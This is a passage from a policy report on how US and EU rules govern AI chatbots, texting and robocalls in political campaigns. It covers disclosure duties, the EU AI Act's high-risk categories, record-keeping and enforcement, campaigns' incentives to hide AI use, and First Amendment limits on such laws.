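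The FCC can fine violators, and it fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire $6 million. State attorneys general can also sue, as can the people who get the calls, who can seek $500 per call or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. At $500 each, 10,000 illegal calls would cost $5 million. Recipients also have the evidence on their phones, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency noticing the calls.

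### The EU's rules for political ads

The European Union's regulation on political advertising covers messages that a party or candidate sends "by any means," whether it hires a firm or does the work itself. This includes text messages and apparently a chatbot's replies. Each ad needs a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor, but the label doesn't have to mention that AI wrote the ad.

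The regulation is most useful for investigations. A firm that provides political advertising services must record what it did, who sponsored the work and how much it charged, and keep those records for seven years. National authorities can demand this information and must receive it within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before a vote. Small firms, which probably include most AI texting vendors, get more time, and in the last month they only have to answer before the vote "where possible." Journalists, approved researchers and rival candidates can also request records and should get an answer within a month. The required records would show who paid for a chatbot, but not its instructions or which model it used.

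*Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026) explains that the regulation also restricts targeting. Online political ads may use personal data for targeting only if the sponsor or platform collected it directly from the person and got separate, explicit consent. Profiling based on political opinions and other sensitive data is illegal. These rules would forbid using a purchased voter file to target online political ads in the EU.

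Enforcement is the regulation's weak point. Most of it took effect in October 2025, and each country chooses its own enforcement authorities and penalties. Hungary's justice ministry confirmed in January 2026 that the country had chosen neither, according to Liberties, a European civil rights group. The regulation also reduced the available evidence, because Google removed its library of political ads after it stopped accepting them.

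### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot suppliers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires the output of generative systems, including text, to carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). If providers follow the marking rule, outsiders with a tool that reads the marks could find AI-written text much easier to trace.

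Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. The law exempts systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for campaign logistics. European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the line falls:

| System | High-risk? |
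|---|---|
| Chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate or policy | Yes |
| System that optimizes the targeting of political ads | Yes |
| App that recommends a party based on a voter's views | Yes |
| Tool that drafts slogans and messages for a party to review and deliver | No |
| Tool that schedules rallies or manages volunteers | No |
| Neutral chatbot that an election authority uses to explain where and when to vote | No |

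The Commission's line fits the research on persuasion better than OpenAI's does. Both restrict persuasive chatbots, but OpenAI also forbids drafting emails, which the Commission's line doesn't cover.

The guidelines on which chatbots count as high-risk are still in draft. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Under the draft, a chatbot's classification doesn't depend on who runs it, so an outside group couldn't avoid the rules by operating independently of the candidate. A general-purpose assistant that lacked safeguards against giving voting advice might also count as high-risk.

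Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. A system lawfully on the market before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore delay these duties by launching early, although frequent upgrades might end the exemption.

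National authorities will enforce most of these rules, but Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. A texting vendor that built its service on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority.

### The incentive to hide the AI

Disclosing the use of AI may make voters trust a message less. In a study by the AAPC's foundation, researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them significantly less and were less receptive to their message. Its report gives no effect sizes, and the result may not apply to text messages, because a warning on a video may suggest that the events in it never happened, which a label on a text message would not.

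Disclosure seems to matter less once someone is talking with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was an AI. But some voters might not reply in the first place because they dislike AI outreach. Convos told Campaigns & Elections that some recipients are reluctant to text with an AI.

How much disclosure hurts a campaign may therefore depend mostly on how many people still reply, which these studies didn't measure. A vendor could measure it by randomly adding a disclosure to half of its first texts. Detecting a drop in the reply rate from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 texts of each kind, together about 1% of the 2.5 million that Vector sent in the first part of 2026.

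If disclosure halved the number of conversations, the campaign in the earlier example, which texted a million people, would win 100 votes instead of 200. At $150 per vote, hiding the AI would be worth $15,000 to the campaign. New Jersey's proposed fine for a first offense is smaller than that, so hiding the AI would be profitable even if the campaign were certain to get caught. Voters would rarely expose it, since few readers in Bai and colleagues' study recognized AI writing.

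Professional norms favor disclosure, though consultants' views vary by partisan affiliation. In an AAPC survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans considered it ethical to produce an entire ad with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%.

### A law or a contract

A law can apply to a campaign whichever model it uses, whereas a usage policy binds only the provider's customers:

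| Rule | Reaches open-weight models | Can compel records | Open to a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage policy | No, if the vendor runs the model itself | Only what the contract entitles the provider to see | No |
| State disclosure law | Yes, if written to cover text | Yes, through an investigation or lawsuit | Yes |
| FCC's ruling on AI voices | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the underlying law has survived one |
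| EU regulation on political ads | Yes | Yes, within days | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes | No |

The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, so a vendor couldn't avoid its rules by giving the chatbot away.

The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment allows rules requiring sponsors of political ads to identify themselves, most notably in *Citizens United* (2010). But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A duty to disclose AI use lies somewhere between these cases, because it concerns how the campaign produced the message rather than who paid for it.

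A duty to disclose AI use is easier to defend for chatbots than for emails. A voter who thinks a chatbot is a volunteer is wrong about whether they are talking to a person. An email that AI drafted and a staffer approved is still the campaign's statement, much as if a consultant had written it.

Bans on false statements are more vulnerable in court than the robocall law has been. In 2014, the federal appeals court whose territory includes North Dakota struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures. The AAPC challenged the robocall law on behalf of consultants who wanted to make automated political calls, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down only an exception for collecting government debts and left the ban in place.

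California's requirement to prove intent probably makes its bot law easier to defend in court, but it makes the law harder to enforce. A prosecutor would need internal messages or the chatbot's instructions to show that the campaign meant to deceive people. A subpoena to the vendor could produce them and might reveal which model the vendor used. If the model was OpenAI's and that became public, OpenAI would learn which customer had been running a forbidden chatbot.
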